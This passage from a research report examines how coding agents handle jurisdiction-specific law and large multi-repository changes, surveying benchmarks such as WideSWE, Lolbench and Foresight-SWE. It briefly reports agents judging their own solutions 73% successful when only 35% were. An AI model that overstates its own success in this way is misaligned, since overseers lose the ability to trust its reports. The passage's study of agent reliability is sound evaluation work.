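Laws can also limit what a system may do when part of it fails. Suppose the shop has four data centres that can each handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receive 700. If one fails, the traffic manager can spread its load over the other three, which then handle about 933 each. But suppose two of the centres are in a country whose law requires customer records to stay there. If one of those two fails, its traffic may go only to the other, which would receive 1,400 requests a second, more than it can handle.

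If *n* data centres are allowed to take over each other's traffic, they can handle the loss of one only if each normally runs at no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity. That limit is 75% with four data centres and 50% with two. With two, the shop therefore has to buy more machines for that country, accept that some customers will be turned away in an outage, or ask whether the law permits an exception. If there is only one data centre, no other can take over its traffic.

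An agent that is asked to "send traffic to the nearest healthy data centre" can write code that is correct in every other country but illegal in one that forbids moving customer records abroad. The defect would stay hidden until something fails, because the code moves no data before then. Backups, error logs and caches can also carry customer records abroad, and a programmer working on one of them may not think of it as a store of personal data.

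### Testing without an answer key

Testers face the oracle problem when no authority can supply the right output for each input. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) uses metamorphic testing, which checks relations between answers instead of the answers themselves. A tester may not know how much tax a certain blind person owes, but US law gives blind people a larger deduction, so that person should never owe more than a sighted person whose circumstances are otherwise the same. A program can generate thousands of such pairs and report each one that violates the relation.

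Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues worked with legal and tax experts to write 16 relations for the 2020 tax year, then applied them, with adjustments, to four yearly versions of OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program. One relation covered the rule that married people who filed separately could not claim a credit for workers on low and moderate incomes. The 2018 and 2019 versions passed the tests for this relation, but the 2020 version failed most of them, which meant an annual update had introduced a regression. In 2021 the law changed to let such people claim the credit, so the testers had to change the relation too.

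A program can satisfy a relation between its answers even though every answer is wrong. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, use the example of US tax brackets, where a single person pays 10% on the first $11,600 and 12% on the next part. The tax on $20,000 is therefore $2,168. A faulty program that charges 12% on everything gives $2,400, but it still satisfies the relation that a higher income never means less tax. The researchers therefore compare how fast the tax rises at different incomes. An extra $1,000 of income should add $100 in tax at $10,000 and $120 at $40,000, but the faulty program adds $120 both times.

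The simplest relation also misses the New York error, because more expensive shoes still carry more tax after the agent's change. A stricter relation would catch it. In New York, doubling the price of a $120 pair should double the tax from $4.80 to $9.60, but the changed function gives $0.40 and $5.20. In Massachusetts, however, a correct program fails this check, because doubling a price of $200 raises the tax from $1.56 to $14.06. The relations therefore also depend on local law, and whoever writes them has to know that law.

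If a change concerns only Massachusetts, it should affect at most 24 of the 720 cases, and the other 696 should give the same result before and after. Checking this relation requires no tax knowledge. Running both versions of the program on many prices would reveal the New York error at once, and an agent could easily do this for every change. The check partly replaces the missing statement about what has to stay the same, but it would also preserve any errors that were already there.

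### Law written as code

The programming language Catala is meant to make it easier to check whether a program matches the law. As Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko describe in *Catala* (2021), each paragraph of a statute has its own piece of code, so a lawyer and a programmer can read the two side by side. The language is built on default logic, where a general rule holds unless an exception applies, which is how legislators tend to write.

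In Catala, one block would set New York's general sales tax at 4% of the price. A second block, marked as an exception to the first, would set the tax to zero for clothing and shoes under $110. If the state repeals the exemption, a programmer removes the second block and leaves the first alone. In an ordinary program, the exemption may be spread across several functions, perhaps mixed with other states' exemptions. If two exceptions apply to the same purchase and neither has priority, a Catala program stops with an error instead of silently choosing one.

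The French public finance administration has used Catala for parts of its tax law, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Similar efforts exist in Denmark, New Zealand and Australia, but most are still pilots, and they focus on fairly mechanical rules, such as tax calculations and benefit eligibility.

Catala can represent an interpretation exactly, but somebody has to choose it. The transitional article Bae studies includes a sentence that denies the companies it covers a separate three-year grace period. It is unclear whether the denial is permanent or lasts only until March 2018. The two readings lead to different results in 189 cases, and the companies' statements match the stricter reading in 130 of them and the more generous one in 59. No court or ministry has decided the question. Bae also cites an experiment with the Australian Copyright Act, in which legally trained people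 wrote programs that differed unless they had first agreed on the key terms.

### What AI models do with the rules

Some people expect agents to handle local laws well because they can read the law of every jurisdiction, which no human programmer has time to do. Others expect agents to apply whichever rule was most common in their training data, regardless of where the customer is.

The second has some support when models answer from memory. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked two models for three income limits in Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, in 50 states and the District of Columbia. Feng asked each of the 153 questions twice, without giving the models access to documents. The models were right in 48–68% of their answers about pregnant women and infants but only 21–28% of those about parents. For 25 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same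 wrong limit both times, and it was another state's current limit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this for 10 questions. One model gave New York's limit when asked about infants in New Mexico.

These counts are conservative, because Feng first checked whether a wrong number was the right state's own limit from an earlier year. Claude made that mistake more often than it used another state's limit. Outdated figures from the right state made up 22 of Claude's 51 repeated errors and 16 of GPT's 62. The standard federal figures, the closest thing here to a most common rule, accounted for only 8 of Claude's errors and 6 of GPT's.

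Models also tend to answer for a particular place when a question doesn't mention one. *Location Not Found* (2026) found that models favoured US answers in several languages, most strongly on questions about government and language. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), chatbots inferred the jurisdiction from the language of the question, which is a poor guide for immigrants and foreign students. A coding agent may make similar assumptions when a work ticket reads "exempt children's shoes from tax" without naming a place.

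The results are much better when a model has the text of the laws. A team of lawyers at the US Department of Labor spends more than six months each year compiling the states' laws on unemployment insurance. Emaan Hariri and Daniel Ho built a benchmark, LaborBench, from this compilation. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, later used 1,647 yes/no questions from it to test STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to develop. STARA searches the states' codes and gives a language model each provision with its definitions and cross-references.

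STARA agreed with the lawyers on 83% of the questions. When Afane and colleagues checked the disagreements against the statutes, they found that many arose because the lawyers had missed self-employment programmes, or the laws that authorise them, in five states. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. Two commercial products scored 58% and 64%, while answering "yes" to everything would score 50%. Afane and colleagues did not correct the commercial products' scores in the same way. Access to all the law is not enough, since the tools still confused related legal concepts and misread exceptions.

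Tax software has improved quickly. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), the best models correctly calculated less than a third of the returns in a set of simplified federal tax returns. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) used returns from the same benchmark to compare answering directly with writing a program. GPT-6 got 66% of the returns for 2025 completely right when it answered directly with web search. The program it wrote from the official forms and instructions got 95% right at the first attempt, and 100% after GPT-6 debugged it against a separate set of worked returns. Claude Opus 5.5 got 64% right with search, 52.5% with its first program and 95% after debugging.

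A program helps because it does the same arithmetic every time and gives a value for each line of the form, so an error can be traced to one line. But the perfect score doesn't rule out errors in the program, because the final test returns reached only about 73% of its branches. Corrections can also make a program worse. For 2024, GPT-6's first program got all 51 returns right, while the version it had debugged by itself got 44 right. Seven of 50 sampled lines from Claude's program differed from the human-written reference. Six were Claude's errors, but in the seventh the reference was wrong because it used $400,000 where the official instructions specify $200,000.

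Official forms are also an easy case, because the tax authority has already combined the year's amendments into one document. Choosing the right provisions is harder than calculating with them. On Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), which covers research questions on US corporate tax, the best score for calculations is about 88%, but no agent exceeds 74% in the category that includes deciding which rules and rulings apply. In June, the best model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) answered 71.7% of questions about food benefits correctly. Vals AI found that a model's use of its tools mattered more than its prior knowledge, and has since retired the test as saturated.

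Bae's experiment shows how much one missing provision can matter. Four models wrote programs for the Korean rule from different selections of the law. For companies covered by the transitional article, Claude Opus 5.5's program for 2015 agreed with 93.5% of their statements when written from a broad selection, but with only 34.8% when written from just the three main provisions then in force. Adding provisions did not consistently help all four models, partly because some reached the same result by another legal route. The scores also depended on the answer key. With the broad selection, Gemini 3.8 Flash's programs agreed with Bae's own version of the rule in 98.9% of cases but with the companies' statements in only 89.0%.

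On this evidence, misplaced rules are mainly a concern with agents that work from memory, and an agent that looks up the law can outdo a team of lawyers on some questions. But the agent has to recognise that it needs to look something up, and the instruction "fix the Massachusetts tax" doesn't mention New York's law. Few studies have tested this situation. Of 61 studies on related legal tasks that Bae reviewed, 57 covered a single jurisdiction, so they could not show whether a correct change for one place had broken the feature in another.

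### Medicaid's new work rules

Most US states are now reprogramming the same feature. A 2025 federal law could require about 18.5 million adults in 42 states and the District of Columbia to prove that they work, study, do community service or qualify for an exemption in order to keep their Medicaid coverage. The deadline was January 2027, but the federal government did not issue the detailed rules until 1 June 2026. *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2026) reports that advocates and consultants expected the rules to undo months of preparation.

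States had started to build systems without knowing what some terms in the rules meant. *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that officials asked what would count as community service, how to calculate half-time school attendance and which relationships would qualify someone as a caregiver. They said that building on working assumptions risked extra costs.

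The final rules still let states differ. A state may accept people's word for an exemption during the first year, but at least six states want documents immediately, according to Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026). In November the government also allowed states to wait until 30 June 2027 before they take coverage away from anyone for not complying, and to use the time to test and improve their systems (Landi, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*, 2026). These two temporary choices alone allow four versions of one federal rule.

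Much of the software comes from a few companies. Healthcare Dive reports that Deloitte and Gainwell each work on the Medicaid systems of at least two dozen states. Reusing code between states can save a company a lot of work, but it also risks repeating the New York error on a larger scale, with people's health insurance at stake.

AI has a part in the rollout of Medicaid work requirements, though public accounts do not show coding agents writing the code for the new rules. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout*, six state agencies have committed to AI tools for automating eligibility checks, and 21 more are considering them. Deloitte advertises that AI built working prototypes for a state health agency's new system, but does not link them to the work requirements.

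In April the federal government had not issued its rules, so even an agent that had read every published text would have had to guess what counts as community service. Agents might help more by lowering the cost of starting again. KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* cites estimates of nearly $6 million for two changes to Wisconsin's system and at least $20 million for the changes in Iowa. If an agent could write and test such changes within days of the final rules, a state could wait for those rules before starting to build.

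## How often do coding agents meet a full specification that spans a large system?

Waiting for the final rules would help a state only if an agent could then reliably turn them into working software. Even when the specification is adequate and the domain assumptions are true, an agent can write code that violates the specification, S. This kind of failure is the easiest to measure, because researchers can prepare tests for S in advance and count how many changes pass.

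### Scoring with hidden tests

Most benchmarks of this kind start from a change that human developers have already made to an open-source project. Researchers restore the code to its state before the change and give the agent a description of what was wanted, but not the developers' solution or tests. They then run two groups of tests on the agent's code. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' solution, so they check the new behaviour. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass on both versions, so they catch regressions. The agent's code usually has to pass every test in both groups.

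A fail-to-pass test for the web shop's retry request might simulate a payment provider that drops the first two calls and confirm that the checkout service makes a third. A pass-to-pass test might check that the shop still sends an invoice. An agent that gets the retries right but breaks invoicing would score zero for that task.

Keeping the tests hidden prevents the agent from fitting its code to them, but it can also make the evaluation unfair, because developers often write tests that check details of their own solution. In one case, the request asked for a certain type of error when a user supplied an invalid value, but the developers' test also required particular words in the error message. With such checks, a benchmark partly measures how well an agent guesses the developers' habits. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed or relaxed them in 88 of the 120 tasks in *WideSWE*.

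The original developers would score 100% on these benchmarks, because the researchers keep only tasks whose original solution passes. The scores therefore don't show how often a human team would have succeeded on the first attempt without reviewers.

### One change in several repositories

A repository is a body of code with its own history, and a large product usually has many. Wang and colleagues searched 1.7 million pull requests from 103 families of related open-source projects. They selected 60 bug fixes and 60 new features that each required changes in two or three repositories. For each task, the agent received one description and a workspace with all the repositories it had to change, plus up to 20 related ones. It had to work out which ones to change, and it solved the task only if every repository that needed changes passed all its tests.

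The researchers tested seven combinations of a model and an agent program, the software that connects the model to the code.

| Model and agent program | Tasks fully solved | Repositories solved | Repositories without regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 42.50% | 63.64% | 90.95% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Claude Code | 37.50% | 56.92% | 92.31% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 35.00% | 55.34% | 90.95% |
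| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Code | 32.50% | 56.92% | 85.07% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 26.67% | 47.83% | 85.07% |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 20.00% | 39.92% | 84.16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Code | 10.83% | 15.81% | 95.93% |

The best combination solved at least one repository in 83.33% of the tasks, but the whole task only about half as often. In 48 of its 69 failures, one repository had all the new behaviour and another didn't, so checking only the finished repository would have missed the failure. Regressions were a smaller problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash caused the fewest, probably because it often changed very little. In just over half of its failures, it identified necessary work but didn't do it. On one task, it planned changes to both sides of a connection and made 113 calls to read or search the code, but implemented neither change.

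Much of the gap between the 63.64% of repositories solved and the 42.50% of tasks solved comes from having to get several repositories right at once. If success in one repository were independent of success in the other, an agent that solves 63.6% of repositories would solve about 40% (0.636²) of two-repository tasks. The best combination solved 43% of them, and it solved 5 of the 13 three-repository tasks (38%), where independence would predict about 30%. So failures tend to cluster in the same tasks, and these totals show no sign of an extra penalty for combining the parts. However, difficulty with coordination may already have lowered the per-repository rate, because in 80% of the tasks one repository depends on what another provides.

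The researchers sorted the best combination's 69 failures into three groups:

- In 26, the agent overlooked a necessary change. The company Sentry, which makes software for monitoring errors, wanted the same new rule in its libraries for the languages Go, Python and Ruby. The agent decided that the Go library was the target, used the Python code as a reference, and left Python and Ruby unchanged.
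- In 2, it recognised a necessary change but didn't make it.
- In 41, it changed every repository that needed changing, but the result was still wrong.

One of those 41 concerns Symbolicator, a Sentry service that makes crash reports readable. The specification required another program to send Symbolicator a structured record of an error, containing its type and optionally the module it came from. The agent made both programs use a plain name instead. Its new test supplied a plain name, another helper left the field empty, and all 18 tests in its local suite passed. The hidden tests sent a structured record, which Symbolicator rejected, so only one of the six fail-to-pass tests for Symbolicator passed. More tests from the same agent would probably have repeated the mistake, so exposing it takes a test by someone who has read the specification separately.

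Omissions are easier to repair than incorrect changes. Wang and colleagues repeated 89 of the tasks with a separate run for each repository instead of one joint run, using the same model, agent program and description. Separate runs solved 12 of the 20 repositories that the joint run had failed by leaving them untouched, but only 5 of the 53 it had changed incorrectly. They completed more bug fixes (13 of 29, up from 10) but fewer features (19 of 60, down from 26), and made about three times as many requests to the model. In a feature task for the automation software Ansible, one program had to read records that another had stored. The joint run looked up how the other program stored them, while the separate run queried the wrong table. Splitting the work by repository thus reduces omissions, but it can also deprive the agent of information it needs to make the parts work together.

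Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 171 similar tasks in *CrossSWE*. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest with 58.48%, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 52.63% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 50.29%. They did not test Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's stronger model. The 16-point lead over the best *WideSWE* score isn't a clean measure of progress, because *CrossSWE* is made easier by a workspace that contains only the repositories involved, so the agent doesn't have to find them. Its task descriptions also explicitly state the behaviour required across repositories.

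CrossSWE gives firmer evidence about how much harder coordination makes a task. The researchers ran the tests on every combination of old and new repositories and kept only tasks where all the changes were necessary. They then derived versions of the two-repository tasks in which the agent had to change only one repository. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 64.55% of these, six points more than when it had to change both. If its success on each repository were independent, it would have got both right about 42% of the time, so an agent that gets one right usually gets the other right too. Even so, incompatible changes were the largest single cause of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures, at 44.2%.

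### Long proposals for large systems

The tasks become much harder when one change affects many parts of a very large program. Developers of big open-source projects often write and discuss a proposal for such a change before anyone starts to code. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu et al., 2026) turns 100 of these proposals into tasks. On average, the proposal has about 5,000 words, the system has 2.4 million lines of code, and the human developers changed about 5,500 lines in 65 files. Nearly half of the tasks come from compilers and programming languages, and 17 come from distributed systems such as Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines.

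The best of 28 combinations of model and agent program solved 14% of the tasks. Partial results were better but still modest. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code passed 52.7% of the fail-to-pass tests and completed 26.3% of the testable sections of the proposals. It passed 73.0% of the individual regression tests, compared with 92.75% in WideSWE. Larger changes probably give an agent more opportunities to break things, but a single compilation error can also make thousands of tests fail.

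The most common cause of failure was missing context from other modules, the parts into which programmers divide a large program. Of the existing files that the human developers had changed, the agents opened 46–86%, depending on the combination, but changed only 37–65% (leaving out one combination that mostly ran out of time). So they never found some files, and they read others without making the changes needed. This comparison is imperfect because a correct solution with a different design might need changes in other files. The hidden tests allow for different designs by checking what the software does through its public interfaces, and the agents mostly failed those tests too.

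However, a proposal is less complete than a full specification, because it describes the purpose and main design but leaves developers to decide how the change fits into the existing system. The proposals name only 7.3% of the classes (units of code) that the developers changed. Peng and colleagues therefore gave three combinations a list of files and a description of the interfaces, both taken from the human solution. With this help, Opus 5 in Claude Code rose from 14% to 34%, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from 3% to 25%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode from 1% to 17%.

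More than half of the best agent's successes in the second test therefore depended on information that the proposal left out. That supports writing more detailed specifications, but a team could rarely provide this information, because somebody would first have to design the change in full. Even with it, the best agent failed two thirds of the tasks, and those failures are harder to blame on an incomplete description.

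### Several agents in one codebase

A team can choose to divide a large change among several agents, but the division is often unplanned because different people ask their own agents for different changes in the same week.

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) split a small job between two agents. Each wrote half of the functions in one Python class, which bundles data with the functions that use it. With full descriptions of the functions, the combined code passed 58% of the tests, compared with 89% when one agent wrote the whole class. With only the functions' names and inputs, the pass rate fell to 25% for two agents and 56% for one. In a typical conflict, one half stores records in a list while the other tries to look them up by key in a dictionary.

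The experiment exaggerates this conflict. Chacón Sartori instructed one agent to prefer lists and the other to prefer dictionaries, and only the agent working alone could see how the class stored its data. When both agents could see that too, the average gap shrank to about 16 points, though their instructions still conflicted. The experiment also used models from 2025.

To repair the mismatch, another agent received the two incompatible halves and had to combine them. With the bare descriptions, its code passed 52.7% of the tests, and adding a report of the conflicts between the halves made no difference. With the full specification and no report, its code passed 88.9%, as many as a single agent's. An agent has to know which side is right to resolve a conflict, and the report only listed the conflicts. The repair was also close to having one agent rewrite the whole class, which would be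 a lot of work for a large system.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used more realistic code in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. They built 155 pairs of requests for existing repositories, as if two developers had each made one without telling the other. In a simplified example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and the other wants an option for descending order. Both agents edit the same line, and each edit works on its own but not when the two are combined.

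In some pairs of requests, the obvious solutions conflict like this, although a joint solution exists. One instance of Claude Opus 4.8 given both requests solved 62% of these pairs, while two instances working in parallel, unaware of each other, solved 16%. In the remaining pairs, the two solutions have to share an interface, and success fell from 86% with one instance to 57% with two. Six other combinations of model and agent program showed the same pattern. In 58% of the parallel failures on conflicting pairs, each agent's change passed its own tests. These failures resemble the cloud outages that Tang and colleagues studied.

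Better tests for the separate requests would not have solved this. When the researchers let agents debug against the official tests, the single agent solved 98% of the colliding pairs, while the parallel agents, each with the tests for its own request, solved only 38%. Telling the agents about each other did not significantly improve their results. With the best of four messaging arrangements, they solved 32% of the colliding pairs and 77% of the others, but used more computation. The agents usually discussed the right subjects, but then read messages too late or failed to do what they had agreed.

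Letting one agent finish before the other started worked much better than running both in parallel. It raised success on colliding pairs to 54% at about the same cost. Showing the second agent the history of edits raised the share of hand-offs in which it overwrote the first agent's work from 15% to 30%. The second agent often treated the earlier edits as failed attempts at the task it had been given. Taking turns is practical for two agents, but the last of 100 agents would have to wait for the other 99.

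Mediratta and colleagues selected pairs that interfere, so their figures don't show how often interference occurs in a company. Most changes made in the same week are probably unrelated. But the experiment shows that a company can't infer from 100 successful pull requests that the combined system meets all 100 specifications.

### Fast progress and the arithmetic of reliability

Benchmark scores go out of date quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, slightly more than tripling each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) later reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research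 are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

At that pace, an agent's failure on a benchmark in September may be a poor guide to what agents can do a year later. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued gains on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and weaker results where success depends on judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Deciding whether a change fits a system that nobody fully understands may well resemble that kind of work more than a task with a known answer.

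Even a long horizon doesn't make a model reliable. A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 24 hours fails half of the 24-hour tasks. If it is equally likely to fail in each hour of work, it completes a task of *t* hours with probability 0.5^(*t*/24). It then completes 97% of one-hour tasks, but 95% success is possible only on tasks of up to about 1.8 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to about 21 minutes. If the horizon grew tenfold, the 1.8 hours would become 18, so a longer horizon does improve reliability, but the task length for 95% success remains much shorter than the 50% horizon. Real failures are less regular, since a short task can contain the one decision that a model always gets wrong.

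By the same arithmetic, if a change has 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole change succeeds in 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of attempts. For the whole change to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time. If the agent tests as it goes, and its tests expose four out of five faulty steps and it repairs them, only 1% of steps remain faulty and the whole change succeeds in 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of attempts. Mistakes like the one in Symbolicator would remain, because the agent's own tests don't expose them.

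Treating errors as independent is a simplification here too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models on 544 simple questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture, arranged in groups of four similar ones. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. Getting a whole group right four times in a row takes 16 correct answers, and these models did so for 85.8% of the groups on average. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the figure would be about 61% (0.97¹⁶). The errors are therefore concentrated in certain questions. Models are more consistent on most questions than a single-try score suggests, but trying again is less likely to help with the rest.

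These percentages don't apply to programming. The models had no tools, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and the researchers chose questions that some model had already got wrong. Individual human testers correctly answered 90.8% of the 136 questions on which the groups were based.

*JoyFrontBench* (2026) tested coding agents on building the parts of web applications that users see. Five models scored an average of 87.69% on individual tasks, but only 51.52% of the applications succeeded as a whole. Across repeated runs, the same model both succeeded and failed on an average of 48.6% of the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time on 40.0% of the problems, failed every time on 22.9%, and had mixed results on the remaining 37.1%.

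For that last group, a team could run the agent several times and keep the best result. In a benchmark, the hidden tests show which result is best. A company that asks for new software has no such tests unless somebody writes them from the specification, independently of the agent.

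## Do coding agents foresee consequences that nobody wrote down?

Tests based on a specification don't show whether an agent avoids harm that nobody mentioned. That is harder to measure, because the researchers have to know what can go wrong without telling the agent. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with pairs of past pull requests from open-source projects, in which the later one repairs a defect that the earlier one introduced. An agent receives only the original task, and the tests from the repair then show whether its code has the same defect.

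### Defects that surfaced months later

The resulting benchmark, Foresight-SWE, appeared in November 2026. It has 212 pairs from 35 projects in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. The median time between the original change and its repair was 88 days, and the longest was more than three years.

One pair comes from pytest, a tool that runs tests for Python projects. These projects often keep the packages they use in a separate folder called a virtual environment, which pytest should skip when it looks for tests. A contributor changed pytest to recognise these folders by a marker file that Python's standard tool creates, and reviewers approved the change. Twenty-three days later, users reported that pytest was collecting tests from their installed packages. They used conda, a popular package manager whose environments lacked the marker file. The note accompanying the repair, GitHub's *explicitly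 detect conda envs* (2024), adds that pytest had previously recognised conda environments only by accident, because the old check looked at more files than necessary. This is an example of Hyrum's law, because users had come to depend on behaviour that nobody had promised.

The researchers identified some pairs from maintainers' remarks that one change had broken something. For more than 90% of the pool, they used a program that traced the lines a repair rewrote back to the change that had last edited them. This can identify the wrong change, such as one that only moved the lines to another file, so the researchers then used language models to check each pair. In a test on 262 cases where maintainers had named the true origin, the tracing program was wrong in 34.4% of them. After the language models filtered the cases, 7.8% of those remaining were wrong. A few of the 212 pairs may therefore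 include the wrong change, but probably too few to alter the main result.

The task description given to the agent states the goal. It must not reveal the defect or prescribe the design that caused it, since an agent could then avoid the defect only by disobeying. The main measure is the foresight resolve rate:

foresight resolve rate = tasks where the code passes all tests for the original task *and* all tests for the later repair ÷ all tasks

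Across eleven models, agents solved an average of 60.7% of the original tasks, but their average foresight resolve rate was 14.8%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest foresight resolve rate, at 24.5% (52 of 212 tasks). Qwen3.8 Flash Next solved the largest share of the original tasks (92.0%) and had a foresight resolve rate of 20.8%.

Agents avoided the defect in about a quarter of the tasks they solved (14.8 divided by 60.7). Models that solved more tasks did not avoid it in a larger share of them. GLM-5.3 Flash solved 80.7% of the tasks and avoided the defect in about one in seven of those, while the much weaker Qwen3.5-27B avoided it in 13 of the 39 tasks it solved. A high score on stated tasks is therefore a poor guide to foresight. The comparison doesn't show that the weaker model is more careful, because the 39 tasks it solved were probably easier than average.

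All eleven models missed a defect that takes one line to fix. The task concerned a library that builds Python classes from a list of fields. Users can supply a function that alters the list, and the agents had to move a check on the order of the fields from before that function is called to after. Many users' functions return a generator, whose items can be read only once. After the change, the check used up the items and left none for the next step. Copying the items into a list before the check solves the problem. The case closely matches an entry in attrs' *Changelog*, where the reordered check appeared on 12 March 2025 and support for generators returned the next day, so the defect was easy to find for anyone who ran the new version on existing code.

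Agents did worse on defects that produce no error message. The average foresight resolve rate was 18.5% for loud defects, where the program raises an error, and 12.5% for silent ones, where it returns a wrong answer. Of the 212 defects, 129 were silent. The lower rate for silent defects is worrying because monitoring is also least likely to reveal them after release. The average rate also fell from 18.3% for defects a developer could repair in under 15 minutes to 2.1% for those that would take over an hour.

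Agents could usually fix the defect when they knew about it, so their main difficulty was recognising that there was something to fix. Given a description of the repair as their task, five of the models completed 91.2% of the repairs on average, while the same five had a foresight resolve rate of 19.9%. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the repairs started from the later version of the project and usually needed only a small change, whereas the foresight resolve rate also counts every failure on the larger original task. But even when these five models solved the original task, they avoided the defect only about 27% of the time.

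### What happens when agents are told to think ahead

If recognition is the problem, a reminder might help. Patel and colleagues added a prompt that told agents to look for cases the description didn't name, by checking how other code calls the part they were changing and what the neighbouring code already handles. They also tried self-review, in which the agent reviews its finished work with the review command built into Claude Code or Codex and fixes any problems it finds. The last column below is the share of tasks solved minus the foresight resolve rate.

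| Model and setting | Original task solved | Solved, defect avoided | Solved, defect present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no help | 84.43% | 18.40% | 66.03% |
| with prompt | 82.55% | 31.60% | 50.95% |
| with self-review | 69.81% | 24.06% | 45.75% |
| with both | 70.28% | 32.55% | 37.73% |
| Claude Opus 5, no help | 77.83% | 24.53% | 53.30% |
| with prompt | 75.47% | 32.55% | 42.92% |
| with self-review | 68.40% | 35.85% | 32.55% |
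| with both | 64.62% | 35.85% | 28.77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no help | 59.91% | 16.98% | 42.93% |
| with prompt | 44.81% | 13.68% | 31.13% |
| with self-review | 57.08% | 18.40% | 38.68% |
| with both | 42.45% | 14.15% | 28.30% |

The prompt greatly improved the two stronger models' foresight and lowered their scores on the original task by only about two points. It made Sonnet 5 worse at both. Self-review raised the foresight resolve rate of all three models, though by only three tasks for Sonnet 5, and always lowered the share of original tasks solved. According to the paper's introduction, Opus 5's 11-point gain comes from the prompt, and review tools don't help, but the detailed results contradict this account.

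A task from the networking library aiohttp shows how foresight can backfire. The original change stopped cancelled requests from releasing a connection too early, but it no longer clearly distinguished releasing a connection for reuse from closing it. Without the prompt, Opus 5 made the same mistake as the human author. With the prompt, it kept the two operations separate but also tidied up related code, which made it fail the original task.

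Whether self-review is worthwhile depends on which failures a team can catch. With self-review, Opus 5 solved 145 original tasks instead of 165, but the number it solved with the defect still present fell from 113 to 69. A team with good tests for the requested behaviour would notice the 20 extra failures immediately and could send the work back, but it would probably not notice the latent defects for months. Self-review looks worthwhile for such a team, while a team with few tests might only replace hidden defects with broken features.

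Neither method comes close to the 91.2% that agents reach when somebody describes the defect. Part of the reason may be that agents overestimate their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents based on the older GPT-5.2 Codex judged the same model's finished solutions to 100 tasks. They predicted a success rate of 73%, but the true rate was 35%. Agents also fix few bugs when their only information is that a bug may exist. Patel and colleagues cite two benchmarks in which agents have to find and repair unreported bugs in a project. The best agents resolved 20.0% of cases in one and 9.5% in the other.

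### People missed every one of these defects

Foresight-SWE cannot show that agents have less foresight than human programmers. A pair enters the benchmark only if a human author introduced a defect that then passed review, so the people involved would score 0% by construction. An agent that scores higher hasn't shown more foresight either, because the benchmark leaves out the defects that people avoided or caught in review.

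Foresight-SWE measures how often agents avoid latent defects that people introduced, but not how often agents introduce defects that people would have avoided. Suppose people make 1,000 changes and leave latent defects in 50 of them. An agent making the same changes might avoid 12 of those defects and repeat the other 38. If it also introduces defects into 4% of the remaining 950 changes, it adds 38 more and ends up with 76, which is worse than the people's 50. If it does so in only 1%, it adds about 10 and ends up with about 48, which is slightly better.

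The foresight resolve rate can also count luck as foresight, because an agent may happen to choose a design in which the known defect cannot occur. Unnecessary precautions don't lower the rate, so an agent could raise its score by adding many unneeded checks. The repairs date from 2021 to 2026, and a model may have seen some of them in training, which would make its foresight look better than it is.

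A fair comparison would start with tasks that the researchers choose without knowing whether anything went wrong. Human programmers and agents would receive the same request, access to the code and kind of review. The researchers would then look for defects in both sets of changes without knowing who had made each one. They would follow both sets for at least several months, since half of the repairs in Foresight-SWE came after more than 88 days. If 5% of the changes in one group and 7% in the other had latent defects, the study would need about 2,200 changes per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

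*Echoes of AI* (2025), a two-phase controlled experiment on how AI assistants affect the maintainability of code, is a partial model for this. The researchers published their plan in advance, which prevents them from choosing the most striking result afterwards. They say their study may be one of the last with a large sample of developers whom AI assistants had not yet fundamentally affected. Comparisons with unaided developers get harder to set up each year, and they may also become less relevant to how companies work.

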